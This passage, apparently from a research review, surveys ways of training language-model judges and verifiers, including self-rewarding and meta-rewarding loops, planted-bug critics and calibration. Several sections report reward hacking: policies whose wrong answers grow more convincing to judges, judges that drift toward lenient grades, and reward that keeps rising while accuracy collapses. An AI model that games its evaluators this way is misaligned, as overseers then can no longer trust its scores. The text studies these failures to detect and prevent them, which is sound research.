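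The judge gained 8.5 of its 12.9 points in the first round. Compared with training on constructed pairs, training on human labels produced a better judge after one round but one that scored 0.7 points lower after four. The two datasets differ in size and subject, so this gap shows only that constructed pairs can do about as well as human labels on this benchmark, not that they are better. A reward model built on the same Llama model and trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8. The judge also still favored the second answer, scoring 91.1 when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when it always came first.

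The gains were much smaller on ordinary answers that people had compared. Over the five rounds, agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and consistent accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. People often disagree about such pairs, which limits how much any judge can improve on them. But these are also the tests in which nobody deliberately made one answer worse.

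### What an off-target answer can teach

The losing answer is usually fluent and correct, but it answers a different question. A judge can therefore get most training pairs right by checking only whether each answer addresses the request. If the request is about the area of the walls, for example, the judge can reject an answer about the ceiling without checking any calculation. The pairs include an answer that adds the wall areas up to 54 square metres instead of 45 only if Mixtral happens to make that mistake. If the mistake is in the intended winner, the judge is trained to prefer the answer that contains it.

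This is an inference from how the pairs are made. Wang and colleagues measured scores by category and didn't test which flaws the judge had learned to notice, but some of their results fit the inference. Five rounds raised the Chat Hard score by 25.3 points and the Reasoning score by only 2.5, while four rounds with human labels raised Reasoning by 6.6. Chat Hard also resembles the training data. Many of its pairs come from LLMBar, a test set introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). As in the training data, many of the worse answers in LLMBar respond to a closely related but different instruction.

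But when Wang and colleagues trained a judge for one round on pairs made by altering coding instructions in the same way, its Chat Hard score fell from 58.9 to 55.9. This way of making pairs therefore can't alone explain the large gain in that category. They also trained a judge on right and wrong answers to GSM8K problems, where the wrong answers were the solver's own mistakes. Its Safety score rose from 69.2 to 79.4, although the problems are school mathematics and have nothing to do with safety. Part of the improvement must come from practice at judging, whatever the pairs contain. The GSM8K judge gained nothing on Chat Hard. On Reasoning it scored 83.0, slightly above the 81.6 of a judge trained for one round on altered reasoning questions.

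*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the judge on three more benchmarks, all scored by consistent accuracy. The baseline is Llama 3.1 70B without training as a judge.

| Benchmark | How the two answers differ | Untrained Llama | Self-taught judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | GPT-4o answered a difficult question rightly and wrongly | 50.3 | 48.3 |
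| RM-Bench | Small differences in content, with style as a distraction | 64.9 | 73.6 |
| FollowBenchEval | Only one answer meets every constraint, such as a word limit | 44.4 | 46.8 |

The judge did not improve on JudgeBench, as one would expect if it had learned little about errors in reasoning. Its gain on RM-Bench shows that it had learned to do more than spot answers to the wrong question. The small gain on FollowBenchEval, about five of 205 pairs, is surprising because a missed constraint is also a mismatch with the request. An answer on the wrong subject may be much easier to notice than one that runs a few words over the limit.

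Saha and colleagues added real mistakes to the training data for their own judge, EvalPlanner. They combined 17,588 of the altered-instruction pairs with 4,141 pairs of right and wrong solutions that Mixtral wrote for MATH problems. EvalPlanner scored 95.5 on the Reasoning part of RewardBench, compared with 88.4 for the later self-taught judge. But it was also trained differently, to write a plan before evaluating the answers, so the real mistakes may not explain the higher score. On JudgeBench, the version built on Llama 3.1 scored 50.9, still level with the untrained model. *J1* (2025) uses the same mixture of data to train a judge by reinforcement learning.

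### Bugs that people planted in code

A person can plant a flaw in an answer more precisely than a prompt that changes the question can. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used flaws planted by people to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reads a programming question and an answer and comments on problems in the code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and its scores served as the reward for training CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

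The planted bugs made the critiques easier to rank. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, and when one does, a contractor may overlook it and not notice that a critique missed it too. With a planted bug, contractors could check whether each critique mentioned it, and they agreed with one another more often.

But a critic trained this way could learn to recognise traces of human editing instead of the bugs. To look for obvious traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better. This rules out obvious traces but not subtle ones, since the larger models may have done better either by understanding the bugs or by noticing the edits.

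On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also tested natural bugs, using answers in which a rater had earlier found a clear problem. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The human critiques were better in this test than on inserted bugs, so the drop doesn't measure how much worse CriticGPT is at finding natural bugs. The natural bugs were less severe, and they were easier for people to find, since a rater had already found them once.

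McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT, which received the same code and a prompt asking for a critique. CriticGPT's advantage was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, where its critiques were at first sometimes less complete than ChatGPT's. According to the researchers, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. They fixed this by generating 28 candidate critiques per answer and choosing one by its reward score and number of comments. Contractors then preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT on natural bugs 62.7% of the time.

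ChatGPT had also received much more training. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more natural problems and raised fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long. So training mostly on planted bugs did help with natural ones.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse on both kinds of bug than critics whose training included planted bugs, according to automatic ratings by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors' disagreements about unaltered code produced a poor reward model. If so, planted bugs helped by making the labels reliable, even though they differ from the mistakes that models make. McAleese and colleagues list that difference among the main limitations of their work.

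Two further experiments show how much the result depends on how difficult the natural mistakes are. CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique confirmed a serious one 24% of the time, while a second rater without a critique marked down only 6% of such answers. But critiques from an early version did not significantly help contractors choose between a working and a failing solution to a hard competition problem.

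### The same wrong step, planted and natural

Inserted and natural bugs differ in severity and type, so it is unclear whether a critic would do equally well on both if the errors were the same. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program had inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then by the correct step. They trained the models to write the statement and the correction, but not the wrong step.

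Wu and colleagues cut solutions off after the first error and let the model continue. The program had planted some of the errors. The others were natural errors, made by a copy of the same base model that had trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma 3 model flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The Qwen2.5 model flagged 100% and 78% on multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones.

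The planted errors were realistic. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step. At least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched one of these planted errors. The models had therefore trained on the kinds of error they naturally made, but still failed to recognise them in their own work.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to context, since a model makes particular errors at particular points. In a simple version of this explanation, the model assigns low probability to most randomly planted errors, so it can learn to flag any improbable step. This shortcut fails on natural errors, which are steps the model itself rated as likely. The study doesn't test that mechanism, and it concerns small models that correct themselves, not judges that compare answers. Still, it shows that a list of planted errors can cover nearly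 all natural ones without teaching a model to catch them.

A language model asked to plant errors doesn't necessarily produce more natural ones. In early trials by Wu and colleagues, models often flagged the mistake in the text or made an implausible one. When Wang and colleagues asked directly for a bad answer, the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for their usual method of altering the instruction.

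More recent projects use a stronger model and check its output. *FormalRx* (2026) trains a model to diagnose errors in translations of mathematical statements into formal language. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to turn 17,000 correct translations into 70,000 faulty ones, following a fixed list of error types. Software removed those that didn't compile and a second model checked the rest, which left 52,521. This check can confirm that an error is present, but not that a translator would be likely to make it.

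Test sets raise the same concern as training sets. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) finds a substantial gap between how language-model judges handle mathematics solutions by real students and how they handle solutions by models. It notes that most benchmarks for judges use model-written answers, whose style and typical failures are more familiar to the judges.

### Explanations for mistakes the solver really made

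In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a verifier on the solver's own attempts, as Cobbe and colleagues did, and plant no errors in them. They also want the verifier to explain what is wrong, which a final-answer label can't teach. Their method relies on a model finding flaws more easily when it can compare the attempt with a reference solution.

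Two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, review each attempt at a problem. The teacher's prompt includes the reference solution, while the student's contains only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A second term in the loss rewards correct verdicts. After training, the student reviews attempts without reference solutions.

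It matters that the student writes its own training text. Wu and Raghunathan found no improvement when they fine-tuned a verifier on feedback the teacher had written. They suggest that once the verifier's own feedback departs from the teacher's, the verifier has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems and revised each rejected solution using the verifier's feedback, for up to 20 rounds. On problems it had initially solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, it reached 20.6% correct with an untrained copy of itself as the verifier. Untrained verifiers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did no better. Training the verifiers raised the final results to 21.7% with the 1.7B model, 26.4% with the 4B model and 27.4% with the 8B model. The trained 1.7B verifier thus did about as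 well as the untrained 8B one. Without any verifier, Qwen3-32B solved 17.8%.

In one problem, a sequence starts with the numbers from 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The solver assumed the limit was the average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. The later starting terms count for more because they enter more of the averages, so the limit is (2 × 2020 + 1)/3, or 1347.

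The trained verifier's explanations are not always sound. In another example, it rejected a wrong answer but criticised the solver for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours, then got the same figure itself. Even so, its feedback has some value apart from the verdict. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the trained verifier's feedback than with the untrained verifier's.

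They also continued training the solver inside the loop, so that it learned to use feedback. After 20 rounds, a solver trained and tested with the trained verifier got 43.3% of the problems right, while one that checked its own work without verifier training got 39.4%. Part of this gap was already present on the first attempt, when the solvers got 31.2% and 29.8%. The 20 rounds then added 12.1 and 9.6 points. A solver trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 30.4%, so learning to use feedback contributed more to the final result than training the verifier did.

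## One model as both author and judge during training

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them, and trains to write more like the ones it graded highest. Because the same network does both jobs, every update changes the judge as well as the author. The self-taught judge also graded answers, but its grades never changed the model that wrote them.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the recipe in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had an early version of the model grade several answers to the same prompt that people had already ranked, and kept a grading only if its scores agreed with the ranking. People supplied no more judgments after this stage. Each round of training that followed had four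 steps.

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the three grades are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a training pair for DPO. If all four tie, the prompt drops out.

Suppose the model scores two answers to the earlier question about paint, giving 4.3 points to the warm, confident one that used the floor area and 3.0 to the correct one. After DPO, the model starts the next round more likely to make the same mistake, and nothing inside the loop would reveal it.

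Over two rounds, the answers improved by most measures. GPT-4 compared the model's answers from before and after the first round. It preferred the new answers in 55.5% of comparisons and the old ones in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. The second round brought a similar gain. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later models. But the average answer more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest the training helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

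The model also seemed to get better at judging. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, it agreed with their ranking 78.7% of the time before the first round, 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. None of the new training pairs contained examples of grading, so Yuan and colleagues think the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the test answers came from people and never changed, while in training the judge compared its own answers, which grew longer. Second, the loop selects the answer with the highest grade, so it depends on how reliable the top grades are. The share of full-mark answers that people had ranked first showed hardly any trend, going from 41.5% to 44.3% and then to 43.2%.

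### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that training a model on its own grades of its own answers soon stalls because it trains the model only to write. The paper adds a third role, the meta-judge, also played by the same model. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the meta-judge compares the written judgments in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The best and worst judgments become a DPO pair, which trains the model to judge as well.

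The experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the grading examples of Yuan and colleagues, and ran for four rounds. The meta-judge contributed pairs only in the first two rounds. The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding training. In both, the researchers favoured shorter answers when the grades were close. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4.

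| Round | Win rate, ordinary method | Win rate, with meta-judge | Agreement with people, ordinary method | Agreement with people, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The model's win rate rose by 14 points with the meta-judge, but its agreement with people was no higher at the end of training than at the start. Agreement peaked after the second round and fell once the model trained only on answers. The test contains 190 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The paper attributes the decline to a growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-written ones in the test.

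A second test addresses this by using answers from the original Llama model. Each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and its picks were compared with GPT-4's judgment. The judges that had also trained on judgments, using the meta-judge, agreed with GPT-4 more often in the earlier rounds. After four rounds, agreement was nearly the same, at 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it.

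The meta-judge itself got worse. When two judgments gave different grades, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Because the judge is trained to write judgments the meta-judge prefers, it learned to give higher grades. Its average grade for the same answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

This drift also weakens the training signal, because grades near the top of a five-point scale have little room to differ. The judge partly made up for this by giving grades such as 4.75, although the instructions called for whole numbers. Using the same model as a meta-judge added another source of bias, because it came to favour whichever judgment it read first. According to the paper, this bias was an obstacle to further progress in the third round.

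### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Neither project could track correctness during training, because most of the prompts had no answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a self-rewarding loop on GSM8K and used the answer key only to audit the results.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B. The model had to return its final answer and a short trace in a fixed format, with its usual written reasoning switched off. This lowered its accuracy on school mathematics to about 21%. In each iteration, it answered each of 128 training problems four times and judged every answer without seeing the answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same problem.

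On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8% over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who relied on the judge would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved a lot.

The judge's pass rate has two parts. If a is the share of answers that are correct, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, correct answers contribute a × TPR to the pass rate and wrong answers contribute (1 − a) × FPR:

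pass rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Before training, the accuracy was 0.209, the true-positive rate 0.964 and the false-positive rate 0.651. This gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

Even at the start of training, more than two thirds of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. In the run for which Zhou gives both rates, training raised the false-positive rate from 0.651 to 0.906 and left the true-positive rate at about 0.965, so the entire increase in approval came from wrong answers. The factor by which acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct fell from 1.48 (0.964/0.651) to 1.07.

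Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate gives the amount by which the judge overstates success:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy, and it reaches that limit if the judge accepts everything. This follows from arithmetic and would hold whatever caused the errors, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. The informative result is how close training came to the limit. For a model that is right 20.9% of the time, the limit is 0.791, and the observed gap was 0.735.

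The formula also explains why the gap was much smaller, about 0.1, when the model could reason in writing. Accuracy was then between 76% and 88%, so there were far fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge was still unreliable, and in one such run it accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. A model working on problems at the edge of its ability would not have the high accuracy that kept the gap small here.

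Since one network wrote and judged the answers, approval could have risen because the judge grew lenient, as in the meta-judge experiment. To test this, Zhou froze the judge as it was before training and had it grade wrong answers written before and after training. The frozen judge accepted the later ones more often, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. On a subset of 128 problems, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model.

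A control experiment replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and kept the rest of the procedure. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself. The same divergence occurs in overoptimisation against a separate reward model, except that here the model scored its own outputs.

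When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma 3 12B, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five. A developer who tried the method once and found no inflation might therefore still see it in another run.

### Other judges accept the same answers

An obvious precaution is to have a different model judge the answers. Zhou showed the trained Qwen3-4B model's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. The table gives the results of one run. The shares of correct answers are calculated from the false-positive rates and Youden's J values he reports.

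| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Correct answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the author | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

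Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, so the weakness was not unique to the model itself. The false-positive rate rose by 20 to 26 percentage points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma's rate had less room to rise because it accepted three quarters of wrong answers from the start. Llama also became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but more than half of that decline came from rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones.

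Requiring all three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, because they tended to accept the same mistakes. After training, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected under independence. Zhou also used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward, and the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose too, from 56% to 85%.

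Selection can have a similar effect without any training. In a test on programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. For a single program, its approval exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests by 20 points. For the program it picked from 16, the difference was 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Committing to an answer first

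The original prompt already instructed the judge to solve each problem independently. Under a stricter prompt to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-problem subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the candidate's answer was visible throughout.

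Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem gave nearly the same result on the full test set. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the author's training. If an author is right 20% of the time, about 95% of the answers this judge accepts would be correct, compared with 21% under the original judging method.

There is a simple reason why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without being influenced by the candidate. It can accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, so

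FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on those problems)

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if it compared candidate answers with its own solutions, it would accept at most about 7% of the wrong ones. It accepted 71.9%, so it can't have been making that comparison, whatever its instructions said. Zhou calls the candidate answer's influence on the judge anchoring. Anchoring would also explain why Qwen2.5-72B repeated the candidate's faulty assumption in the earlier probability problem.

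However, the comparison makes the method look better than it should, because the author was much weaker than the judge even though both used the same network. The author had to answer without written reasoning and answered about 20% of the problems correctly, while the committing judge found the correct answer to 97% of the problems in the subset. A developer with such a judge could train the author directly on the judge's answers, or let the author reason. The experiment provides little evidence about the more useful case, in which checking still helps after the author has answered as well as it can.

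The bound also offers little protection when the model tends to make the same mistake in both roles. Suppose that, for the earlier fence that needs 11 posts, the model answers 10 in 60% of independent attempts and 11 in the other 40%. A judge that commits to its own answer first will accept the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one only 40% of the time. The bound here is 1 − 0.4, or 60%, so the judge stays within it, but training on its verdicts would still make the wrong answer more common.

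In the programming results, whether committing to a solution first helped depended on the judge's ability. When Qwen3-8B selected among the same 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap between the approval rate and the share of working programs from 38 to 23 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

Zhou also used the hidden-candidate check as the reward in training. Over three runs, the check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and its approval rate stayed close to the true accuracy. Accuracy didn't improve, which is unsurprising because even using the answer key as the reward had added only 3 points. The check also worked with Gemma as the author, but Qwen3-4B did the solving, so one model no longer filled both roles.

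These results come from a single author, who tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on grade-school problems that current models solve easily. The check also requires a final answer that software can match, which an essay doesn't have. Zhou leaves open what a judge of essays would have to commit to.

### A late collapse, and a few known answers

Self-judgment can also greatly improve accuracy before it fails. In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a pretrained Qwen3-4B model solved GSM8K problems with written reasoning. The same model then read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "Yes".

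Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as fast as when the answer key supplied the reward. Zhou had found no improvement on the same problems. The most likely reason for the difference is that the model could write out its reasoning here. Such a rapid rise suggests that it could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to do so consistently and mark its final answer. As long as most of a model's solutions are right, its own approval is a useful training signal.

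Rentschler and Roberts then continued training far beyond this point. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply and the written reasoning became formulaic. If they had stopped soon after accuracy levelled off, they would have avoided the collapse and the run would have looked like a complete success. But knowing when to stop requires a measure of accuracy from outside the loop.

Adding three frozen judges from other developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The researchers prevented it by putting the correct answer into the judge's instructions for a small share of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

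The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few prompts with known answers are enough. As an invented example, suppose honest solutions are correct and earn a "Yes" with probability 0.90, while persuasive wrong answers earn one with probability 0.99 when the judge lacks the correct answer and 0.0001 when it has it. Persuasion then gains ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1, on an ordinary prompt and loses ln(0.90/0.0001), or about 9.1, on a prompt with a known answer. The two balance when roughly 1% of prompts have known answers. If the reward were the probability itself, they would balance near 9%. The logarithmic reward penalizes confident rejection so heavily that a few checks can offset the gains from persuasion on many other prompts. The model writing the solutions also can't tell which prompts have known answers.

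Rentschler and Roberts offer a different explanation, that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Either way, the known answers covered the same kind of problem as the rest, so the result doesn't show whether known answers to 1% of mathematics problems would keep a model's judgments of history essays reliable.

### Outside checks in large systems

Moonshot built a related check into Kimi K2's training. It had the model critique its own answers on open-ended tasks and kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable results, so the critic regularly received outside evidence about the current model's outputs. The benefit for open-ended tasks depends on how well what the critic learns from checkable tasks transfers to them. Training the earlier self-taught judge on GSM8K solutions gave mixed results on such transfer.

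DeepSeekMath-V2 concerns mathematical proofs, where matching a final answer is not enough. Its verifier reads a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. A verifier trained only to give the right score can earn its reward while criticising flaws that don't exist, so DeepSeek added a second learned evaluator to check whether the criticisms are justified. This evaluator can catch invented flaws, but it can't catch real flaws that the verifier leaves out, because it only examines the criticisms the verifier makes.

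In DeepSeek-V4, the policy serves as its own reward model. A rising reward can therefore reflect better answers or a higher false-positive rate, and only labels from outside the model can distinguish the two. Those labels also need to cover what the model writes late in training, because in the experiments above the judge looked adequate at the start.

### Critics that train alongside the generator

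Several 2026 projects keep the author and the critic separate but train both. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that the two may adapt to each other while results on independent measures stall or decline.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, give a reason to accept that risk. They had critics of different sizes comment on the same draft, and had one author model revise it using each critic's comments. A judge rated the larger critics' comments as better, but on average the revisions hardly improved. When they gave the same comments to a larger author model, the revisions improved considerably. A critic's usefulness therefore depends on what the current author can do with its advice, and advice that helped an early version of the author may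 be useless to a later one.

The method alternates between training the critic and training the author. The critic writes several comments on one draft, the author revises the draft in response to each, and a language-model judge reads the whole exchange. The judge scores each comment on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the author followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The critic trains on these scores. Then the author trains to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 author from 72.3 to 76.7, and the trained 8B critic was more helpful than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters.

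In this design, a third model scores the exchange, so the critic can't simply reward the outputs it prefers. But the other two models can both learn to exploit the third model's mistakes. WritingBench also uses a language model for scoring, so it might not reveal a preference that its scoring model shares with the third model.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge fixed but changes the criteria it applies. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the author's stories in pairs on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion is added and given half of the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally. When the fourth criterion is added, each of the first three counts for one sixth. A story's reward is the share of the other stories that it beats.

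Comparing stories with each other avoids the crowding of scores at the top of the scale that the meta-judge produced. Even if every story improves, the average win rate within the group remains one half, so the reward can still separate better stories from worse ones. But this also means the average reward doesn't measure progress, so tracking it requires an outside measure.

With a fixed list of criteria and absolute grades, the reward in their experiments climbed steadily while the win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. The new method kept improving beyond 1,000 steps. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares short stories, it beat the original Qwen3-4B in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for the fixed list. Human readers preferred the new method's texts to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The human result is the strongest evidence because the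 readers had no part in the training. The new method differs from the fixed list in both the form of the grades and the order of the criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A system can also use an outside check to decide whether to keep an update. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and revise the prompts, tools and memory around an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps. In each round, the system looks for weaknesses in the agent's recent work, updates its list of criteria and proposes changes. It adopts a change only if the agent's success rate rises by more than 5 points on separate validation tasks. On other tasks not used in this process, the average success rate of an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. The critic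 can still misjudge the agent's weaknesses, but it doesn't grade the validation tasks that determine whether its proposals are adopted.

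## Calibration measured while the rewarded model is learning

In the self-rewarding experiment on school mathematics, the judge's approval rose while accuracy stayed flat, and this was visible only when answers were checked against a key kept outside the training loop. When a reward is a probability, logging it alongside the correctness of each answer can also show whether it stays calibrated as the policy changes.

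Calibrated scores can be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. A developer can therefore keep every answer that scores above 0.9 as training data and send those near 0.5 to a person. A calibrated reward is also higher for an answer that is 99% likely to be right than for one that is 55% likely, whereas a verdict of "correct" rewards both equally.

Calibration also limits overoptimisation. If the scores are calibrated on everything the policy writes, their average equals the policy's accuracy, so the average score can't rise unless accuracy does. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove more generally that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers. But the scores have to stay calibrated on text the policy hasn't written yet, which is difficult.

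### A calibration error worked out

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and uses only three scores.

| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Difference | Difference × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.12. The gap between the average score (0.72) and the accuracy (0.60) is also 0.12, because the evaluator is too confident in all three bins. If it had been too confident in one bin and too cautious in another, the average score could have matched the accuracy even though both bins were miscalibrated.

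If 60% of answers are correct, an evaluator that scores every answer 0.6 has a calibration error of zero. It would be useless as a reward, because identical scores give the policy nothing to learn from.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the constant guess and 0.21 for the original evaluator, despite the evaluator's calibration error. Changing the evaluator's three scores to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.19. Afrin and Shihab therefore use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures and calibration error as a secondary one.

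### An early test with unfamiliar text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the problem, now mainly of historical interest. It tested one small reward model on pairs of English summaries, and again after software had translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's confidence was the Bradley-Terry probability of the summary it ranked higher.

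| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did much more damage than unfamiliar prompts. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which always changes the responses even when the prompts stay the same.

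LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. When they altered a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they altered most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. That improvement is weak evidence that the model judges well, because an evaluator that can no longer tell two summaries apart is well calibrated if its confidence is near 50%. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether the human preferences still applied to such garbled text. A policy in training still writes fluent text, so the milder shift is probably more informative about calibration during training.

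### Overconfident judges

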